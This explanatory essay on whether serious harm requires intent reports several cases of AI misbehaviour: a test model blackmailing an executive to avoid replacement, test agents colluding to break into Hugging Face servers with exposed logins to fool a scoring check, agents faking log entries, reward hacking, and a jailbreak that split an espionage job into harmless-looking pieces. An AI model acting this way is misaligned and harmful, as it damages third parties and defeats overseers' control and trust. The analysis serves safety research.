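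In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model would do harm nobody asked for by putting the company's Claude Opus 4 in charge of e-mail at a fictional firm. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In 96 per cent of runs, the model threatened to expose the affair, though nobody had told it to protect itself or suggested blackmail. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would do this in a real office.

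### What it means for a machine to intend something

Whether these systems intend anything depends on how we define intent. Ward and colleagues propose a definition that applies to both people and machines. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been certain anyway. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not want to water them if they were sure to grow without her.

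In symbols, let a be the action the agent takes, a′ another action open to it, and o the outcome. E[U(a)] is the score, or utility, that the agent expects from a. Eₒ[U(a′)] is the score it would expect from a′ if somebody guaranteed that o would happen anyway. The agent intends o if, for some a′,

E[U(a)] ≤ Eₒ[U(a′)]

A second condition excludes side effects by requiring that o contain nothing superfluous. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and would keep her money if she could get only one of these. All three together explain the donation, so she intends them all. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but she doesn't intend that, because the other three outcomes explain the donation without it.

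Ward and colleagues also account for luck by holding an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent meant to cause it. A spy who sends a false signal to lure a submarine into a minefield intends that result if the submarine receives the signal. If the signal fails and the submarine happens to enter the minefield anyway, the spy hasn't intentionally caused that result.

The agent in the first section deletes safety records to cut costs. Suppose its score is the money it saves, and deleting the records saves $10,000 in storage while keeping them saves nothing. A worker later gets hurt because nobody could look up a known fault. The table shows what the agent would score by keeping the records if somebody guaranteed each outcome.

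| Outcome guaranteed anyway | Score for leaving the records alone | Does the agent intend this outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The company saves $10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, as its goal |
| The records disappear | 10,000 | Yes, as a means to the saving |
| The worker gets hurt | 0 | No |

The agent intends the deletion but not the injury, because the injury itself saves no money. This would be true even if the agent had been certain that the injury would follow. It would then be like the driver who flees the police through a packed market.

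This definition requires only a system that chooses actions by their expected results, not one with consciousness, feelings or malice. Intent depends on what the system expects, which may be wrong. Ward and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which a man is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend this death, because he didn't know whom he was about to hit.

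The definition builds on one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Ward and colleagues think the earlier version fails when an agent can't control whether its best possible outcome happens. Imagine a video app that scores points when people keep watching, so it shows them addictive videos. It would score highest if the user fell asleep with the app running, but it can't make that happen. According to Ward and colleagues, the earlier definition implies that the app intends the user to "watch" while asleep but doesn't intend the watching that its addictive videos cause. Under their own definition, the app intends the watching that its videos cause and doesn't intend the user to "watch" while asleep.

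An AI system's expectations are hard to observe, so Ward and colleagues also suggest testing its behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the system acts differently. When researchers put the coin right in front of the original CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised taking the aspirin, which suggests that it gave its first answer to get the user medical help.

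The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Or it may have recognised them, but the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In the second case, Ward and colleagues accept that teaching him may have been intentional.

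Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test for intent matches their definition only for an agent that always finds the best action, however its circumstances change, and that changes its behaviour only to score higher. Real models only approximate this. The test is also easy to pass. Even a thermostat passes, because it stops heating once somebody else has warmed the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and think that talk of intent is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. This seems right for predicting what a system will do, but deciding whether to blame it would take more than this test.

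A defender of the claim that great harm requires intent could therefore point out that a machine planned the deletion of the safety records, just as a machine does the planning in Vermeer's extinction scenarios. But the machine's owner wanted only a lower storage bill.

### Harmful steps from harmless instructions

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for harm of this kind in computer-use agents, which operate programs and websites on a user's behalf. They define an unintended behaviour as an unsafe one that departs from what the user wanted, even though the instructions were harmless and nobody was trying to manipulate the agent. The agent's written reasoning must also show that it was working towards the harmful result, which excludes slips such as clicking "Delete" when trying to save a file.

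In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to create a restricted account on a computer that people log in to remotely. The agent turns on password logins for the whole computer, making it easier to break into. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent probably intended to change the setting, because it had misread this as part of the task, but probably didn't intend to weaken security, since that would not have helped it finish.

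Jones and colleagues searched for such cases automatically, starting from ordinary tasks in OSWorld, a standard test for computer-use agents.

1. A language model studied each task and proposed a harm that could plausibly happen during it.
2. It reworded the user's instruction slightly to make that harm more likely, while keeping the request realistic and harmless.
3. The agent carried out the new instruction, and an automated evaluator checked what it had done.
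4. The system used the result to reword the instruction again, and repeated the test.

The first two steps produced 361 reworded instructions. Starting from these, the search made Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku behave harmfully in up to 72.5 per cent of cases involving the operating system and 60.8 per cent of those involving several programs. It also succeeded against the larger Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's Operator. Human reviewers confirmed 117 instructions that led to harm, and these also caused problems for a range of other agents.

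These rates are much higher than users should expect in everyday work, because the system kept rewording the request until something went wrong. Although the search was looking for harm, the final instructions were ones that an ordinary user might type, so the same harm could occur without anyone intending it. To use invented figures, if only one request in 100,000 led to serious harm and agents carried out 10 million requests a day, there would still be 100 such cases daily. The study doesn't estimate either figure.

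It also can't show what share of agents' failures involve this kind of planning, because Jones and colleagues left out general mistakes. They expect better models to make fewer of those, but they consider misjudging what the user wants a more basic safety problem. Other researchers think inconsistent mistakes deserve much more attention.

### The hot mess theory

The best-known fears about AI involve a very intelligent system that relentlessly pursues one wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this assumes great intelligence comes with great consistency. Humans are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet he described us as a "hot mess" whose goals change and whose actions undermine one another. He suggested that more intelligent AI systems might be less consistent too.

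He and others tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, January 2026) by giving a model the same task many times and dividing its error into two parts.

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. A model that makes the same mistake every time has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its error-incoherence.

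error-incoherence = variance / error

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put one of ten sets of worked examples before each question and collected three answers per set, so the variance includes sensitivity to wording as well as chance.

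Their most consistent finding was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with shorter and longer reasoning than the median for that question. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but inconsistency accounted for a much larger share of the error in the longer one. They found a similar pattern in SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

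The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, a smaller share of errors was inconsistent in the larger Qwen3 models than in the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest questions.

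Hägele and colleagues also trained their own small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

The paper also includes a survey that Sohl-Dickstein ran in 2023. Some people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by how consistently they pursued their goals. The ones judged more intelligent were judged less consistent. Only 11 people did the ranking, so the survey is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

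Averaging several answers made o4-mini more consistent on GPQA. In theory, averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, and the results closely matched this. But averaging is of little help once an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. In Ward and colleagues' terms, the system wouldn't have intended the meltdown, because it was neither the system's goal nor a means to one. This would be the clearest case yet of great harm without intent, since no person would have intended it either.

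The theory is compatible with worries about reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into a model's failure to learn what its training rewarded and its developers' failure to reward what they wanted. They think their tasks had little of the second problem, since a multiple-choice question has a known answer. If developers do reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect that mistake to dominate as models improve, because a better model gets closer to whatever its training rewarded. They therefore conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

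### Whether rarer failures explain the result

One objection is that the measure might go up simply because a model fails less often. Suppose an agent takes a single test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and fails with probability p. Its average score is 1 − p, so its bias is p and its squared bias is p². The variance of its score is p(1 − p). The squared bias and the variance add up to p, which is the error.

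| Failure rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 run in 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 run in 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 run in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Error-incoherence is therefore 1 − p, so for a single test it contains no more information than the failure rate, p. An agent whose failure rate falls from 50% to 1% becomes more "incoherent" by this measure, although most people would call it more reliable.

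Over many tests, error-incoherence can distinguish between agents with the same average failure rate. Suppose one agent always fails the same test out of ten and passes the rest, while another has a 10 per cent chance of failing each test. Both fail one test in ten on average, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 because its failures are completely predictable, and the second has one of 90 per cent. Multiple-choice questions add more information, because a model that is always wrong can still be inconsistent in which wrong answers it chooses.

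Hägele and colleagues say that their measure describes what errors look like rather than how often they happen, and that a model can have less error but more error-incoherence. That distinction doesn't answer the objection that error-incoherence only reflects rare failures, but some of their results do. Models got more answers wrong on questions that needed longer reasoning, so under that objection error-incoherence should have been lower there, but it was higher. The comparison within each question is also hard to explain this way, because accuracy hardly differed between the two groups. On easy questions, larger models made fewer errors and error-incoherence also fell.

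The objection is more convincing for large models on the hardest questions, where total error fell as error-incoherence rose or held steady. Part of that pattern could reflect fewer failures. Even so, the larger models would have reduced their consistent mistakes at least as fast as their inconsistent ones, which is much less alarming than the word "incoherent" suggests.

### Criticism and replies

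The word "incoherent" caused much of the argument about the paper. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objects that readers will take it to mean confused or unable to follow a plan. He also thinks the results on model size are mixed at best and don't justify conclusions about systems far more capable than those tested.

One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM's post that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The authors accepted that some of the writing, especially in the blog post, overstated what the results implied, and they revised it. They still defended the main argument. They argued that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments, because other trends in AI have held from small models to large ones.

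RobertM also imagined a model with a variance of one in 1,000 and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error would be variance, and he asked why that should reassure anyone that it wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests. The author answered that this would be a much better position, because any goal the model wrongly pursued would differ between copies and change over time. He made an exception for models whose training had rewarded a bad goal.

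The two also disagreed about a model that hides its aims. The author argued that the framework covers this case because such a model would consistently reach an outcome its developers didn't want, which would appear as bias. RobertM replied to another reader that the model would behave well while people were measuring it, so it would look inconsistent but friendly. RobertM has the stronger point, because the measurements compare a model's answers with a known right answer and so can't detect a bad aim that affects its behaviour only outside the test. This doesn't mean that any of the models in the study had such an aim.

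Another reader thought that the finding about length was obvious. Everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, and there is no reason to expect more deliberate misbehaviour on those tasks, so mistakes will make up a larger share of the error. The comparison within each question was meant to rule out difficulty as an explanation, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests why it may not. A long argument may plausibly support several of the possible answers, where a short one may support only one or two. Longer reasoning would then come with more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering it. The link between length and inconsistency would still be real, but we couldn't conclude that long reasoning makes a model inconsistent.

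Another commenter pointed out that varied behaviour isn't always a failure either. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably because opponents could exploit a fixed pattern. This matters little for multiple-choice questions, but it would make the measure hard to apply to an agent that negotiates or competes with others.

The paper had defenders too. One argued that a highly capable system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it would know the best way to pursue that goal, so finding that capable models mostly fail in different ways would be evidence against such a system. He still thought a fair summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. This seems about right, particularly since the experiments date from the summer of 2025 and used models much less capable than the leading ones now.

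The measure also compares separate attempts at a task, so it can't show how consistently an agent acts within one attempt. Suppose an agent does its work properly nine times out of ten, but on the tenth it spends hours breaking into another company's computers. If each run is scored as pass or fail, the agent's error-incoherence is 90 per cent, yet its behaviour in the tenth run is organised and persistent. One author acknowledged that the team hadn't studied whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with one another. Consistency within a run matters for serious harm, and OpenAI's agents seem to have shown it in the Hugging Face intrusion.

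How consistent an agent would need to be to cause harm depends on what it has access to. At a chemical plant that stores tonnes of poison, one bad command might be enough, even if the agent would have chosen a safe one on every other attempt. Harm that takes hundreds of steps would need an agent, or a group of them, that keeps working towards the same end throughout.

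## What recorded AI incidents show about intent

Many of the best-known AI failures come from experiments that researchers designed to provoke them, so records of harm outside the laboratory are a better guide to how often people intend to cause it. The most comprehensive public collection is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that had gathered more than 1,200 cases by late 2025, mostly from news reports.

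### Counting the cases

Hoffmann took a random sample of 200 cases from the database and sorted them into six categories by how the harm came about. Somebody wants the harm in three of the categories, and nobody does in the other three.

| Category | Who wants the harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and usually the user | An app that makes fake nude images of real people |
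| Misuse | The user | Hateful messages in a celebrity's cloned voice |
| Attacks on AI systems | The attacker | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | Nobody | A false facial recognition match that leads to a wrongful arrest |
| Failure of human oversight | Nobody | Staff who accept the results of a flawed voice check |
| Integration harm | Nobody | Scheduling software that gives shop workers unpredictable hours |

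In integration harm, the least familiar category, a system works as its makers intended but does damage because of where people use it. Police in Chicago began using a gunfire detector in 2016, and it sent officers out about 70 times a day. Officers then reached emergency callers more slowly and were less likely to make an arrest at those calls. The police had hoped for the opposite, and this could happen without the detector malfunctioning.

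AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions and bias, contributed to 89 of the 200 cases, more than any other category. Some cases had several causes, so the categories overlap, but Hoffmann found that most of the harm was unintended.

In 48 cases she couldn't tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary AI system or built one for a harmful purpose, because outsiders rarely know which model produced a fake image or a scam. Somebody intended the harm in either case, and the only doubt is whether the developer did too. At least 24 per cent of the sample was therefore deliberate, even without counting the cases she could classify.

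In other cases, the intent itself was unclear. A company may deploy a system knowing that it will hurt people, or without having thought about them, and the result can look the same from outside. Hoffmann presumed that such harm was unintended unless there was evidence to the contrary. This rule is sensible when nobody can see how the company made its decision, but it probably classifies some deliberate harm as unintended. She also warns that the unintended categories include negligence and even "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm", so not all the harms in them were blameless accidents.

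The reliance on news reports probably has the opposite effect. Journalists prefer striking stories, so Hoffmann expects the database to contain too many cases of misuse and too few of integration harm. Harm that builds up without any single event, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, hardly appears. Nobody has measured how large either bias is, so the exact split between intended and unintended harm is unreliable, but both are common unless the biases are enormous.

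The count also gives every case the same weight, whether a shop rigged its search results or somebody died, so it can't show whether the worst harm is usually deliberate. Hoffmann found only a weak link between a system's capabilities and its tendency to do harm, but many of the systems involved were too simple to plan and carry out an attack. Nine months after she published, a group of much more capable agents did so.

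### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published its own technical report in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report.

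OpenAI's staff wanted to measure how well two models could hack. One was a research model the company never planned to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other method.

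OpenAI ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. Companies use the results of such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so OpenAI had a safety reason for taking this risk.

Many of the tasks were impossible, though ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this. They estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken through the flaw provided. OpenAI's tests included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, these made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task could give up or look for another way to pass, and these models rarely gave up.

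The agents could discuss their tasks because some had found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they expected a check on how each agent had obtained its flag, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. They set out to find a way to fool that check.

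OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Everything the agents did afterwards to get past the check, including attacking Hugging Face, depended on their false belief that it existed.

The agents went to Hugging Face looking for files that would help them pass. On 10 July one of them found working login details that the site's users had left exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. They ran commands on 41 servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

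### What the agents were trying to do

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online, a form of reward hacking. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since many were already sure their tasks had no solution.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Scoring was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and an agent might want an earlier record either to learn about the scoring or to find a solution. Whichever report is right, the agents were trying to pass a test and had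 no apparent wish to damage Hugging Face.

The agents still intended the break-in under Ward and colleagues' definition, because it was a means of passing, and an agent that was certain to pass anyway would have had no reason to attempt it. They probably didn't intend the trouble it caused Hugging Face's staff, since that did nothing for their scores. A person who broke in for the same reason couldn't plausibly call it an accident, just as Morris was convicted despite saying he had meant no damage.

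The agents also seem to have understood that nobody had authorised the attack. These models write out their reasoning as they work, and the investigators found many passages in which agents described their actions as outside the task, but none in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

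A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts. But these passages are better evidence than the Replit agent's message that it had "panicked", because OpenAI's agents wrote them while deciding what to do, before anyone asked them to explain their actions.

### The agents that held back

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the attack malicious and took no part in it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using login details it had no right to.

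In a third case, an agent considered e-mailing a researcher from an account it had no permission to use, to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the other agents first, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found the exposed logins and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. It seems to have had scruples about sending a misleading e-mail but not about breaking into servers.

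Such restraint made little difference overall. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. At most about 50 did not, and nobody has shown that they refused. Some may have been busy with other work.

None of the agents told a person what was happening, and only three to six considered it in all the records the investigators searched. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anybody outside. A simple way to contact staff might have helped with the second problem, but not the first.

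### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long or more. They couldn't read all this themselves, so they had other AI agents search and summarise it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in the summaries. They noticed no lies, but accept that they might have missed some. The summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent being studied, so they may make that agent look better than it should.

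The records weren't fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of them, an agent had faked some entries to see whether it could fool the scoring program. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

OpenAI had locked away the research model that did most of the hacking, so nobody could rerun it to see whether it would behave the same way. The investigators and OpenAI had also agreed to leave out several questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI had responded.

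It is also unclear why the attack faded. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents' control shut them down, but they don't know what. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the following day. The limited damage is therefore weak evidence that the agents would eventually have stopped on their own.

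### Who supplied the plan, the resources and the knowledge

The agents did the planning, and as far as the reports show, no person chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to work together on it. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others that were looking for ways to fool the scoring. When the attack began, other agents started organising and divided up the work. An agent whose run was nearly over passed its notes to another that had the same task and more time. Some agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest.

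They also overwrote each other's work, saw patterns that weren't there and wasted days on a check that didn't exist. Even so, they kept working towards the same goal across hundreds of separate runs.

Almost everything else came from people, who had supplied it for other reasons.

| What the attack needed | Who supplied it | Why they had supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The agents | To pass the test |
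| Computing power | OpenAI | To run tens of thousands of agents, some of them for days |
| Hacking skill | OpenAI, through training | To build capable models, whose skill it then wanted to measure |
| Persistence and teamwork | OpenAI, through training | To solve long and difficult problems |
| Freedom from the usual filters | OpenAI | To see what the models could do |
| Working logins | Hugging Face users | They had exposed them by mistake |

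This attack partly supports the claim that serious harm requires a malicious person with a plan, money and know-how. It did need a plan, money and know-how, and they didn't come together by pure chance, because OpenAI had spent heavily to create skilled and persistent agents. But nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and the agents that planned it weren't people, which counts against the need for a malicious person. The case is much weaker evidence about what a catastrophe requires, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

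OpenAI may also have unintentionally contributed to the inclination to attack through its training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI later found that this sort of cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the research model. Agents had also become more likely to probe systems they weren't supposed to touch and to share information in serious breach of the rules.

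OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and others reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
2. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of ExploitGym in which agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
3. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service that they were using to communicate. The next day, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it.
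4. On 7 July, after rebuilding the service and fixing the weakness they had found, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were inside Hugging Face's servers four days later.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling such incidents didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

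### Similar behaviour, and a deliberate attack

Some of this behaviour had appeared before. OpenAI reports that in late May, agents doing unrelated research found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them to store files on the site. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have reportedly improvised message boards too. But the agents in July were taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, so their attack can't show how often agents break into systems during ordinary work.

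An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was deliberate. Anthropic said that hackers working for the Chinese state used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. By its account, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The hackers got the model to help by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and telling it that it was testing security for a legitimate firm. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

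AI agents carried out most of the steps in both attacks. The spies knew that their attack was unauthorised and hid this from the model. At OpenAI, the staff did not know that an attack was happening, although the agents identified it as unauthorised. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts and look for others like them, but that would not have helped at OpenAI, where the people running the agents were trusted employees doing their jobs.

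The espionage campaign is good evidence that malicious people will use AI agents if they can. If Anthropic's figures are right, the hackers still set the goal and chose the targets, but the model did much of the skilled work that once made an attack on thirty organisations expensive.

### Accident, misalignment, negligence or misconfiguration

The most reassuring reading of the Hugging Face intrusion is that it was an ordinary misconfiguration. OpenAI had switched off filters, given agents impossible tasks and relied on flawed barriers. OpenAI says that the usual instructions and software around its products can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside its task, and that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it checked. These are preliminary results from the company's own experiments, but such safeguards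 very likely make some difference.

Misconfiguration explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face better than it explains why they did. Most employees don't open a filing cabinet just because someone left it unlocked. Over 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the message board for some hours joined the attack, even though they had a clear rule about how to do their task. If OpenAI had repaired only the barriers, its models would still have been willing to look for other holes.

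The Foundation for American Innovation calls the intrusion a normal accident, in Perrow's sense. OpenAI describes it in similar terms, as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents together caused something that none of them would have caused alone. The agents also moved from one step to the next far too quickly for staff who didn't yet know there was a problem to intervene.

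But Perrow did not apply his term to disasters that came from large, avoidable mistakes. By 7 July, OpenAI staff had seen agents exchange messages, get onto the internet and take over an internal service. After that, much of the combination was no longer unexpected. These earlier events resemble the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which should have prepared the operators at Three Mile Island but didn't. The behaviour during training is another reason to doubt that the events were as rare as OpenAI suggests.

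OpenAI also calls the agents' behaviour misaligned, and this is well supported. They pursued something that the company hadn't intended and apparently recognised this, so the attack wouldn't count as a mistake even under DeepMind's narrower definition. People who doubt that a program can recognise anything can still accept that the models reliably produced unauthorised attacks in these conditions, and that training had probably made this more likely. Nobody has shown that the agents had any lasting aim beyond passing the test and helping one another pass it.

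Calling the agents misaligned doesn't clear OpenAI of blame. A company that trains, runs and supervises a system is responsible for noticing when it misbehaves, and OpenAI had six weeks of warnings. Negligence seems the best description of its conduct on the present evidence. Fixing the known weakness before restarting was a real precaution, but a reasonable person who had just found agents in control of an internal service would probably have wanted to understand how they were cooperating before launching tens of thousands more.

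The evidence for recklessness is weaker. The staff on call in June knew that agents were communicating, and those who restarted the tests knew about the takeover, but neither report shows that anyone expected the agents to attack another company. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine that question.

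## Whether unintended harm can reach catastrophic scale

The Banqiao dam failure and the Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people though no one intended it, but a global catastrophe would be far larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or more than halves the world's economic output for over a decade. The Second World War, in which governments killed deliberately for six years, killed perhaps 3 per cent of the world's population. No technology has yet caused harm on Bostrom's scale, with or without intent, so the argument over whether one could do so unintentionally depends largely on how safeguards fail.

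### The arithmetic of barriers

Suppose five barriers stand between a hazard and a catastrophe, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the probability that all five fail together is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If the hazard arises 1,000 times a year, we would expect one catastrophe a century.

As with backups in complex systems, a shared cause of failure makes a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose that one time in 1,000 something defeats all five barriers at once, much as the crash at Goldsboro defeated most of a bomb's safety devices. The probability of a catastrophe then rises to about 0.00101, roughly a hundred times higher. A sixth barrier with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

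Now suppose that a person or a machine is trying to get through, and can make 20 independent attempts at each barrier. The chance of passing any one barrier is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The chance of passing all five is

(1 − 0.9²⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.52

so the persistent agent succeeds about half the time. With a single barrier, it is about nine times as likely to get through as a random failure is. With five barriers it is about 52,000 times as likely, and with ten it is nearly three billion times as likely. If greater harm has to get past more barriers, deliberate effort matters more as the harm grows. This is the best mathematical argument for the claim that catastrophes need a planner.

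The calculation still holds if the planner isn't human or doesn't want harm, as long as it keeps looking for ways around obstacles. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face to pass a test.

The 52 per cent figure assumes that a barrier stays open once the agent has passed it. If the agent had to get through all five barriers in a single attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts would be only about 1 in 5,000. An AI system whose errors vary from one attempt to the next might be closer to this case, because it might not build on its own progress. The figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, so the agent has to find new approaches rather than repeat one that has failed.

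The calculation also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. In practice, somebody may notice one and stop the agent. The table shows how much this assumption affects the result.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the whole effort | Chance of passing all five barriers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.02% |

Even modest detection therefore removes most of the advantage of persistence, but only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had detected its agents' earlier misbehaviour but kept running the tests.

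Finally, the agent's goal has to require getting past the same barriers that prevent the catastrophe. A burglar may pick locks all night to reach the jewels, but he has no reason to then break into the power station next door. People who fear AI and people who doubt the danger disagree about whether an AI system with a goal other than catastrophe would have a reason to break through those barriers.

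### The RAND study of extinction

For their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer's team at RAND began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

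| Threat | Why some people would probably survive | What might kill them too |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs | Nothing that the team found |
| Disease | Some communities would isolate themselves | Several designed pathogens, spread worldwide, and a way to reach the isolated communities |
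| Climate change | People could move to new places, even the poles | A few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases, which would last for hundreds or thousands of years |

The required mass of gas is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, so industry could physically produce it.

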